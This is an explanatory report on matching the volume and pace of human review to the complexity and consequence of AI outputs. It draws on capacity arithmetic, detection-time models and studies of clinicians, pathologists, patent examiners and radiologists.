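# Matching the volume and pace of human review to the complexity and consequence of AI outputs

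## What a reviewer does and how review load is counted

In human review of artificial intelligence (AI) outputs, a person checks the work of an AI system that drafts messages, sorts documents, flags posts or recommends decisions. Organisations use it because the systems sometimes make mistakes and someone has to answer for them. Whether review helps depends on how many outputs reach a reviewer in an hour, how long each one takes to judge, how rare errors are, and how much harm a missed error does.

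An *item*, or case, is one AI output that may need checking. The reviewer compares it with something else (a customer's account, the original letter, a platform's rules) and then approves it, changes it, rejects it or passes it to a more senior colleague. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, adopts four conditions for this work from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, real authority to disagree, and the intention to do the job properly. The EDPS also says the organisation has to give reviewers enough time.

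### What the items look like

In customer communications, the item is a message, such as a reply about a refund, an answer to a patient's question about a prescription, or an investment firm's newsletter. The reviewer checks the facts and whether the message promises something the organisation cannot deliver. At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, service workers received suggested replies from an AI assistant. In a survey reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), about 64% of them agreed that the suggestions were good and about 7% disagreed. Some industries regulate this kind of review. FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokerage firms, requires a qualified manager to approve in advance most written material that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. Letters to 25 or fewer get looser supervision.

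Document routing means deciding where a document goes next. The system assigns an invoice, claim or application to a category and often extracts a few figures, and the reviewer checks the label or figures against the document. A wrong label may only leave a letter in the wrong department for two days, but it can also determine what someone receives. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged overrides.

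In content moderation, the item under review is a post, image or video that an automated system has flagged as possibly breaking a platform's rules, and the reviewer decides whether it does. Large platforms often hand this work to subcontractors, whose staff judge the harm in a flagged item within seconds. Much of what they look at is violent or otherwise distressing. Reviewers can err by leaving a harmful post up or taking a harmless one down.

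### Before or after the output takes effect

Review before an output takes effect can stop an error. For example, a reviewer can correct the refund amount in a draft message before the customer sees it. However, every item has to wait for a person. With review afterwards, the output goes out at once and a reviewer examines it later, often checking only a sample. This can reveal a faulty pattern, and someone can then correct the record or apologise, but the first customer has already read the message. The EDPS regards the window before an output takes effect as the most consequential for human oversight. For later checks, its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests analysing a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%.

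FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes a rule change under which US brokerage firms would decide, using written, risk-based procedures, which retail communications need approval before use. One reason given is the speed and volume at which AI can generate messages.

Live conversation falls in between. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, in which an AI system chatted with customers while a worker supervised and could take over. Workers could not watch everything, so a monitoring algorithm also alerted them to problems. Of 11,069 chats the system handled, the algorithm passed 44.1% to the worker because the request was beyond the system's abilities, and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers stepped in unprompted in 12.3%. The remaining 35.0%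 ended without a worker stepping in.

Customers in the frustrated group rated the service 0.93 points lower, on a five-point scale, than customers in comparable chats that a person had handled throughout. Where workers had stepped in unprompted, the gap was 0.52. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since the frustration alarms tended to come late in the chat. That seems right but incomplete, because ratings also fell by 0.86 in the chats that never needed a human, so part of the drop probably reflects how the system writes. In a conversation, some of the output has always taken effect before anyone intervenes.

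### Complexity, consequence and errors that get through

*Time per case* is how long a reviewer spends on one item. *Complexity* is how much reading, evidence and judgement a reviewer needs to tell whether the item is right. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence.

The time reviewers spend on an item can differ greatly from the time it needs. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that the workers believed an AI system had extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted several types of error. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each wrong figure and 55 on each correct one. They corrected 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column of the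 table. They caught 31% of the errors that only someone who understood the reporting rules could see.

Those percentages are *detection rates*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. The wrong outputs they miss are *escaped errors*, which pass review and take effect. Reviewers also spoil correct outputs by changing them, which Beck and colleagues count separately as overcorrection. A single detection rate for a whole team can mislead because it depends on which errors are in the outputs the team reviews.

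*Consequence* is the harm an error would do if review missed it, including how hard that harm would be to reverse. It doesn't always rise with complexity. A one-line message that gives the wrong dose is simple to check but could injure someone, while a forty-page report saved in the wrong internal folder may take half an hour to sort out and do no harm.

### Automation bias

Reviewers sometimes accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, a tendency called *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, overlooking problems that the system did not flag and acting on wrong advice. A moderator who works only from a queue of flagged posts is exposed to the first form, while a clerk who approves drafted replies is exposed mainly to the second.

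*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI-suggested rating. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

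Other experiments find much less of it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The 38 changes from right to wrong give a bias rate of about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

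These results are less contradictory than they look. The 7% figure covers all assessments, including those where the advice was sound, whereas the radiology figures cover only cases where it was bad. The procedures also differed in a way that probably matters. In both of the milder experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. A reviewer who opens a finished draft has no answer of their own to defend, so ordinary review is closer to the radiologists' situation.

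Reviewers' performance also depends on the effort a correction takes and their attitude toward AI. In the emissions study, workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also made fewer needless corrections. Workers with a favorable view of AI let more errors through, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no consistent difference.

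### The arithmetic of capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the basic constraint on review in one line:

V × L ≤ C

The *review load* is V × L, where V is the number of items that need review in a period and L is the reviewer time one item needs at the required depth. The *review capacity*, C, is the reviewer time available in that period. The *coverage ratio* is capacity divided by load, C/(VL). When it drops below 1, reviewers skip items or rush them.

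For example, four reviewers with six attentive hours each have 1,440 minutes a day, enough to check 480 items at 3 minutes each. If the system produces 2,400 items a day, the load is 7,200 minutes and the coverage ratio is 0.2. The team can either spend 36 seconds on each item or spend the full 3 minutes on one in five and leave the rest unreviewed.

Suppose that 2% of the outputs are wrong, which makes 48 a day, and that a 3-minute check catches 90% of the errors it covers. Checking a random one in five outputs then covers about ten errors and catches about nine, so about 39 escape. Spending 36 seconds on every output catches more errors if the shorter check finds more than 18% of them. Reviewers can easily exceed that rate for misspelt names, but 36 seconds may not be enough even to open the contract in which they have to look up a promise.

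Either way, the organisation sees fewer errors than it makes because, as Naito points out, institutions observe only the errors that review detects. The team in the example sees about nine corrections a day and does not directly see the other 39 errors. Some of those return as complaints or corrections, often to the same staff. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, therefore count the human effort in an AI-assisted task as the review time plus the expected effort of repairing the errors that review misses. If half of the 39 return and each takes 20 minutes to fix, the repairs use more than a quarter of the next day's capacity.

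Australia's Robodebt scheme rushed human review, with great harm to the people affected. From 2016 to 2019 it compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

Checking the inequality is simple arithmetic once L and C are fixed, but it is uncertain whether an institution can put reliable numbers on them. Naito, who worries mainly about fields where submissions grow faster each year than the number of reviewers, calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutional capacity. Naito proposes calibrating it by plotting error rates against the volume each reviewer handles and setting the limit below the point where errors start to climb.

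L is awkward to use because items differ so much. One patent application may have three claims and ten pages, while another has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Naito also splits the time into identifying the kind of statement (fact, inference or opinion), judging it by the standard that fits, and acting on the verdict. The last part is easy to leave out of a time study, but writing the reasons for a rejection can take longer than reading the item.

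Review capacity, C, is usually smaller than the staff list suggests. Bartolucci and Vivo define it as the capacity of the scarce people who can judge the output, often senior reviewers or specialists, rather than as headcount or total hours. Other duties reduce it too, and under the EDPS checklist, people on oversight work should do nothing else at the same time. On Taobao, the average worker had about three chats open at once and spent 248 of the average chat's 462 seconds in its window.

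### Why an hourly average hides the problem

On a manageable day, the four reviewers might receive 480 items, of which 432 are easy and need 2 minutes each, while 48 are hard and need 12 minutes each. The workload would look fine on paper, with a total of 1,440 minutes, an average of 3 minutes per item and a coverage ratio of 1.

If the manager turns the average into a pace of twenty items an hour, a reviewer who spends the same time on every item gives each one 3 minutes. That is a minute more than an easy item needs and a quarter of what a hard one needs. Even reviewers who spend more time on hard items will sometimes run out of time, because hard items arrive unevenly. An hour's twenty items take 90 minutes to review if five of them are hard. If hard items arrive at random, someone on this team will have an hour that bad about once a day, and the daily figures will not show it.

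A limit on the number of items has the same weakness. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload quota for each shift. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, recommends a separate maximum for each risk tier as well as for each reviewer and period. This helps when the riskier items also take longer to review. But an item's consequence doesn't always match its complexity, so a tier may still mix 2-minute items with 12-minute ones.

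Automation can shorten the average task while making task lengths vary more. On Taobao, chats that the AI system was able to take on became 16.8% shorter on average after it was introduced. Chats the AI finished alone were 64.6% shorter than comparable ones handled by people. Chats that a worker took over because the request was too difficult were 19.1% longer, and those taken over after the customer lost patience were 40.8% longer. These figures are only a rough guide to review time because they measure the whole chat rather than the time the worker spent attending to it. A manager who saw only the 16.8% drop would have had reason to raise the hourly quota, even though the chats that needed a person were taking longer than before.

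## How time per case affects the errors a reviewer catches

A manager who sets a review pace is guessing at what reviewers would miss with one minute per item instead of three. Bartolucci and Vivo use this formula for it in their mathematical model of AI-assisted work:

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

The time a reviewer spends on one output is r, and p(r) is the chance that the output still contains an error afterwards. If nobody reviews it, r is zero and the chance is p0, the AI system's own error rate. More review lowers the chance towards p∞, the chance of an error that this reviewer would miss even with unlimited time. The reviewer's speed at finding the other errors is κ (kappa), which Bartolucci and Vivo call verification skill. The constant e is about 2.718.

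The shape comes from assuming that in each moment of review, the reviewer finds the same fraction of the remaining findable errors. With κ at 1 per minute, the reviewer finds half of the findable errors in the first 42 seconds, half of the rest in the next 42, and so on.

Setting p0 to 2%, p∞ to 0.1% and κ to 1 per minute roughly reproduces the example of the four reviewers, whose 3-minute check caught 90% of errors.

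| Review time per item | Chance that an error remains | Wrong outputs left per 10,000 | Share of errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00% | 200 | 0% |
| 36 seconds | 1.14% | 114 | 43% |
| 1 minute | 0.80% | 80 | 60% |
| 2 minutes | 0.36% | 36 | 82% |
| 3 minutes | 0.19% | 19 | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 0.11% | 11 | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 0.10% | 10 | 95% |

Reviewers catch most errors in the first few minutes they spend on a case. Of 200 wrong outputs, they catch 120 in the first minute, 44 in the second and 16 in the third. Extending the review from five minutes to ten catches about one more, and they miss the last ten however long they look.

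### Where the formula is probably wrong

Bartolucci and Vivo assumed this curve rather than fitting it to data. They think an organisation could estimate its own curve from its logs if it followed outputs after approval and recorded which ones later needed more work. Until someone does that, we can still check which parts of the curve are believable.

The start of the curve is doubtful. It is steepest at zero, which implies that the reviewer catches errors fastest in the first second, before reading a word. According to the table, the team would catch 43% of errors by spending 36 seconds on every output, far above the 18% needed to beat a full check of one output in five. Suppose instead that the reviewer needs 30 seconds to read the customer's message and open the account before checking begins. A 36-second review then includes only 6 seconds of checking and catches 9% of errors, while a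 3-minute review still catches 87%. Of the day's 48 errors, the team would now catch about four by spending 36 seconds on every output and about eight by fully checking one in five, which reverses the table's result.

The floor, p∞, is easier to believe, although it depends on the reviewer as much as on the output. The online workers in the emissions study missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, and another five minutes with the same figure would not have taught them those rules. A reviewer who knew the rules, or had them open while reviewing, would have a lower floor.

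In practice, it is hard to tell a floor from a slow decline in missed errors, because a queue mixes errors that reviewers find at very different speeds. Suppose half the errors in a batch of customer replies are typos, which reviewers find at a κ of 3 per minute. The other half are promises the company can't keep, which have a κ of only 0.2 because the reviewer has to look up the terms. Reviewers catch 57% of all errors after one minute per reply, 73% after three and 93% after ten. The slowdown after the first minute therefore doesn't mean the floor is near, though a manager could easily read it that way. Nearly every error left after three minutes is a bad promise, because reviewers have already found almost all the typos.

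The model also treats a missed error as equally harmful whether the review was short or long. Bartolucci and Vivo call this a crude simplification, since careful reviewers may catch the worst errors first.

### Physicians checking drafted replies

*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports on a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about a stomach virus for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

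At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five noticed the problem with the child's message, and only one corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

At least 65% of the physicians missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited the draft and still sent the error to the patient. An organisation that treats edits as proof of review would have counted these physicians as careful.

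At least 13 of 20 physicians missed a typo in the name of a medicine, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that reviewers quickly catch easy errors such as typos. The online workers in the emissions study did far better with slips, but each of them was comparing a single figure with a table. The physicians were reading whole messages, with nothing to show which word was wrong.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the other misses either, because primary care physicians know the signs of a blood clot. The main fault in those two drafts was an omission. Every sentence about a stomach virus can be true and sensibly worded while the draft fails to tell the patient to go to the emergency department. Rereading the draft is a poor way to find such an error. The physician has to go back to the patient's message and work out what the answer should have been, which takes longer and is most of the work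 the draft was supposed to save.

The simulation shows little about the effect of review time. Medical Economics gives no review times and describes no comparison between hurried and unhurried physicians. The detection rate was at most 35% for each error, at an unknown value of r. Another minute per message might have raised it a lot, or the physicians may have had all the time they wanted and stopped looking because the drafts read well. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

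### How long clinicians spend on drafts in practice

In a working clinic, unlike in the simulation, physicians can ignore the draft and write their own reply, and most do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In the live trials, clinicians typically used between 12% and 20% of drafts, although use in one trial, by Afshar and colleagues, later reached about 36%. Clinicians in that trial used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal edits or none. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how often a draft reaches a patient unchanged, and it is less informative about how often physicians overlook an error in a draft they have decided to use.

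Hu and colleagues describe a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The drafts came from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and current models probably do better. In the formula, a better model lowers p0 but doesn't change the reviewer's κ.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) measured how AI-drafted replies affected the time physicians at UC San Diego Health spent reading and answering patient messages. A random half of the 52 volunteers got drafts immediately, and the rest got them three weeks later. Another 70 colleagues, who got no drafts, served as a further comparison. The researchers calculated times from the health record's log of clicks. Reading time ran from opening the patient's message to starting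 a reply, and reply time ran from starting the reply to sending it.

Across 10,679 replies, reading time rose by 21.8% and the replies became 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the uncertainty ranges from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so drafts may have saved some writing time or none.

For physicians who got drafts immediately, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. At an ordinary reading speed, five seconds is enough for about twenty words, and two drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues quote in full have 103 and 160 words. Some physicians will have read the rest while editing, and others will have seen at a glance that the draft was useless. Still, five extra seconds at the median probably leaves little time for checking. By default, each reply that began as a draft included a statement to the patient that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it.

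Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found a similar trade at a Dutch university hospital, using 919 messages from 100 clinicians. When clinicians kept at least a tenth of the draft, they took a median of 53 seconds to start the reply and 74 seconds to finish it. When they began with a blank page, the figures were 34 and 88. The total came out about equal, at 153 and 157 seconds. Where they started from the draft but threw most of it away, the total was 171 seconds. Clinicians chose for themselves when to use a draft, so these figures partly reflect which messages suited one. (The 34 seconds before a blank reply also suggest that half a minute of preparation is a realistic assumption for this kind of work.)

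In the Dutch data, clinicians did not appear to look longer at longer drafts before deciding to use them. Among replies that kept a good part of the draft, the shortest group had drafts with a median of 34 words and the longest group had drafts with a median of 100. Clinicians spent 56 seconds before starting on the short ones and 55 seconds before starting on the long ones. Editing time did grow, from 43 seconds to 145, so they may have done their checking then.

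Drafts that nobody needs also take up time. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Mandal and colleagues followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. Turnaround was 6.76% shorter with drafts, which NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports as about 20 seconds per message.

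If all of those 20 seconds were working time, a clinician who receives 100 messages and answers 20 of them would save 400 seconds. Glancing at each of the 80 unneeded drafts for 5 seconds would cancel that saving. The 5 seconds is an assumption, but the example shows why it matters which messages get a draft.

Physicians often feel that drafts help even when they save no time. In a trial with 162 clinicians that Hu and colleagues summarise, reading and writing times did not change, yet scores for workload and exhaustion fell. A draft that supplies a kind opening sentence may well make the job less tiring, but so does thinking less hard about the answer, and nobody can tell from a time log which has happened.

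Whether an AI draft saves time seems to depend on how much the reviewer has to change. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with physicians' own replies, using 146,000 patient conversations. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that her diet might need adjusting, but the physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* that colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks that editing three-quarters of a draft may take longer than writing from scratch, and guesses that the share has to fall below 30% before the benefit is substantial. These figures are a practitioner's estimates, as the team has not yet measured editing time.

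The usual statistics are less helpful for commercial customer service, where Bartolucci and Vivo point out that research typically measures tasks completed per hour or mean handle time, the average time a worker spends on a contact. Handle time falls both when the drafts are good and when workers stop reading them. Even the Taobao experiment, which recorded how long each worker had a chat window open, doesn't separate time spent reading a suggested reply from time spent talking to the customer. To measure its own κ, a company would have to log when a draft appears, when the worker sends it, and whether the customer comes back about the same problem.

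### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach and colleagues, deliberately varied how much time people had to make tumour-cell estimates, which none of the message studies did. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, saw the same 20 images twice, once without AI assistance and once with it, at least two weeks apart. In each round, they worked against a 10-second countdown for half the images.

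To measure reliance on the AI, the researchers compared three numbers for each image, namely the person's first estimate, the AI's advice and the person's final estimate:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. If a pathologist first said 40%, the AI said 20% and the pathologist settled on 30%, reliance is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. Staying at 40% would give 0 and switching to 20% would give 1.

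Average reliance was 0.48 without the ten-second countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues also sorted participants into four bands of professional experience, and reliance was about 0.06 lower with each higher band. The countdown therefore raised average reliance by about as much as the difference between adjacent bands.

Relying more on AI advice when short of time makes sense if the advice is usually good. Without the AI, pathologists' hurried estimates were off by 15.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.6 for unhurried ones. With the AI, the figures were 12.2 and 11.7, so hurried pathologists who had the AI's help did better on average than unhurried pathologists who didn't.

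The downside of hurrying shows up when the AI's advice was bad. In 19 of 280 hurried assessments, the AI led someone to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, judged against a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. The same happened in 19 unhurried assessments, but the hurried errors were larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4. That fits Bartolucci and Vivo's suspicion that time affects the severity of the errors reviewers miss as well as their number. This is only weak evidence, because each group had just 19 cases and the size of the errors varied widely within both.

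The measure also ignores direction, so a pathologist who reacted to the advice by moving from 40% to 60%, away from the AI's 20%, would score 0.33. And people's estimates vary from one session to the next even without advice. If they vary more under a countdown, the gap between first and final answers grows, and so does apparent reliance. Rosbach and colleagues ran a regression in which the weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, but noisier first estimates would raise that weight too. Some of the increase is probably real, and some may be noise.

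Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied less. They also note that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, which a 10-second countdown may not imitate well. Unlike someone facing a countdown, a reviewer with a long queue can give a difficult item an extra minute.

### Patent examiners who lose hours

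Plotting missed errors against minutes spent in ordinary work records could easily produce a detection curve that slopes the wrong way. Reviewers give hard items more time and still miss more errors in them, so slow reviews would look worse than fast ones. Comparing fast reviewers with slow ones has a similar flaw, because the fast ones may be more experienced, more lenient or assigned easier items by chance.

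Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied patent examiners, who decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent. The US Patent Office gives each examiner a number of hours per application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10% to 15%, presumably because senior examiners are expected to work faster. At the top grade in the study, examiners have about half the time they had at the lowest.

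| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, all fields (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
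| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

The grant rates come from more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners. When Frakes and Wasserman also adjusted for years of experience, the total rise shrank to 10.3 percentage points, which is still large compared with an overall grant rate of 68%.

Other signs of effort changed in the same direction. Examiners search for earlier inventions and publications that might rule a patent out. After promotions, they supplied a smaller share of the references listed in the final patent. The share was about 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after adjusting for experience. They also made less use of rejections for obviousness. These take longer than any other kind of rejection because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier sources and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Rejections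 on other grounds levelled off but did not fall. This is what one would expect if reviewers who are short of time first miss the faults that take longest to find.

Frakes and Wasserman judged the quality of the extra patents by looking at inventions whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Inventions approved by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be patented at both offices than inventions approved by GS-7 examiners. Foreign decisions are an imperfect guide to which US patents are valid, but this difference makes it hard to argue that promoted examiners had simply become better at recognising good inventions.

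This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between speed and leniency, mainly because Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner before and after promotion. If an examiner was lenient all along, that can't explain a jump after promotion. Easier applications are also an unlikely explanation, since supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group. The researchers also checked whether applicants had already filed in Europe or Japan, which examiners can't influence, and found no meaningful change after promotions.

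The timing of the increases in grant rates counts against experience as an alternative explanation. Examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, but their grant rates jumped when they moved up and then tended to fall if they stayed at a grade long enough. By the ninth year at GS-14, the rate was more than 5 points below its level when they arrived. Examiners seem to have gradually learned to build good rejections in the hours they had, until the next promotion reduced those hours. Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern either, because examiners also get raises within a grade without a change in their hours.

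Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as a cause of the higher grant rates. The last two promotions let examiners sign decisions with less oversight, and they may put in less effort when nobody checks their work. However, grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when oversight did not formally change. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight at those promotions. They add that examiners who were simply putting in less effort would have little reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular.

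The study shows that the examiners were far from the point where more time stops affecting decisions. They spent 19 hours on an average application, and losing a tenth of that time still changed what they decided, so even a long review can be too short for the item. The study can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the applications deserved a patent.

Naito generalizes from the patent evidence that reviewers become more lenient and less reliable when they have less time per item. The loss of reliability probably carries over to AI outputs, but whether reviewers become more lenient depends on what happens when they run out of time. US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. Many AI review screens also favor approval, because approving a draft takes one click and rejecting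 it requires a typed explanation. Hurried reviewers using these screens will tend to let errors through. If a platform instead kept every flagged post hidden until a moderator cleared it, hurrying would leave more harmless posts hidden.

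## Why detection falls with pace, long shifts and rare errors

A clerk approves a wrong refund letter at four in the afternoon, the 180th letter of the day. The letters may have been coming too fast to read properly, the clerk may have gone too long without a break, or the clerk may have stopped expecting errors because the first 179 letters were fine. These causes need different remedies, though managers tend to attribute them all to tiredness. A break doesn't slow the queue, and errors remain just as rare when the queue is slower.

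Most of the research concerns people who look at images for a living, mainly radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

### Too many items an hour

Radiologists have good reason to study pace. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) reports that the on-call workload at one Dutch hospital roughly quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, while the number of radiologists on call stayed the same. AI has not clearly eased the workload. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites three meta-analyses, covering 12 studies, that found no significant time savings from AI tools.

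In the most direct test of pace, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans at their usual speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at the usual speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster one. Four of the five did worse when hurried. The experiment was small. Radiology Business's *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a critique by Muroff and Berlin, who object that many articles on reading speed rely on a few radiologists and a limited number of scans.

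Hospital records offer larger samples but less control. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) counted the known errors of 16 specialists in brain and spine imaging at a US hospital. The specialists made 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.6 on busier shifts. The rate peaked at 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 scans. (That is 2.26 times the lowest rate, or 126% higher, not 226% higher as reported in the article.) Above 90 scans the rate fell to 2.07, but few shifts were that busy.

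Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. The exact figure is less certain than the trend, because they searched for the cut-offs that divided the data most sharply. They also could not adjust for how hard the scans were or how long the shift lasted. A radiologist who reads 80 scans in nine hours has under 7 minutes for each and is also more tired by the end, so the data don't separate the effects of haste and fatigue. The limit would also be expensive, because reading 19 scans a shift instead of 80 takes about four times as many shifts. It would prevent fewer than two known errors per 1,000 scans, though the true number is probably larger because the hospital detected only a fraction of its errors.

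Other studies found no effect of speed, or the opposite of the expected one. *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, found that radiologists had spent longer on the scans they got wrong, 16.3 minutes against 14.8 for the others, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. A smaller comparison in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* found almost no difference, with 25.8 minutes for CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 for the others. Neither result shows that speed is harmless, because harder scans also take longer to read.

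Brown, Burck and Neep (2024), in *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, found no significant link between hourly workload and accuracy at an Australian hospital where radiographers take X-rays and give a first opinion on them. Accuracy was always below 85% when the average load exceeded seven examinations an hour, but the measure counts a missing opinion as a failure, so busy radiographers may have skipped opinions rather than given wrong ones. The workload figure also covers the whole department. It rose by almost half from the night shift to the day shift, and by almost half again from day to evening, while the number of radiographers typically went from one to two to three, so the load per person was probably no higher in the evening than at night.

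#### The Shanghai night shifts

At one hospital in Shanghai, junior radiologists write the emergency reports and senior radiologists check every one before release, much as people review AI drafts. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,338 of these reports. The seniors corrected 25.09% of them on day shifts and 21.91% on night shifts. The hourly load was also lower at night, at 20.22 reports compared with 26.12 during the day. The juniors may have written better reports at night because they had more time, but these figures don't establish that.

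The details don't support that very well. The difference in corrections could easily be chance (p = 0.24). In the first part of each shift, the load was about 30 reports an hour by day and by night, yet the seniors corrected 28.9% by day and 22.9% by night. Later in the night, the load fell by two-thirds, to 10.3 reports an hour, but corrections fell only to 19.0%.

The correction rate also fell in the second part of the day shift, from 28.9% to 22.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the juniors may have settled in and learned from feedback, but they can't rule out that the seniors checked less strictly as they tired. Nobody in Shanghai independently checked the reports that the seniors had passed. A correction rate is an *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject. Like handle time, it falls both when drafts improve and when reviewers check less carefully.

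### Too long without a break

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss more submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and more aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Mackworth then reproduced the decline in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

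The two broad explanations for why detection falls over a long shift are that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than the observer can restore them, or that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. The decline is steepest when events come quickly, when the signal is faint, and when the observer has to hold one event in memory to compare it with the next.

Mackworth's observers also had no second chance to see a signal if they looked away at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such fleeting signals with medical scans, which stay on the screen until the expert moves on. Like those scans, a drafted reply stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on.

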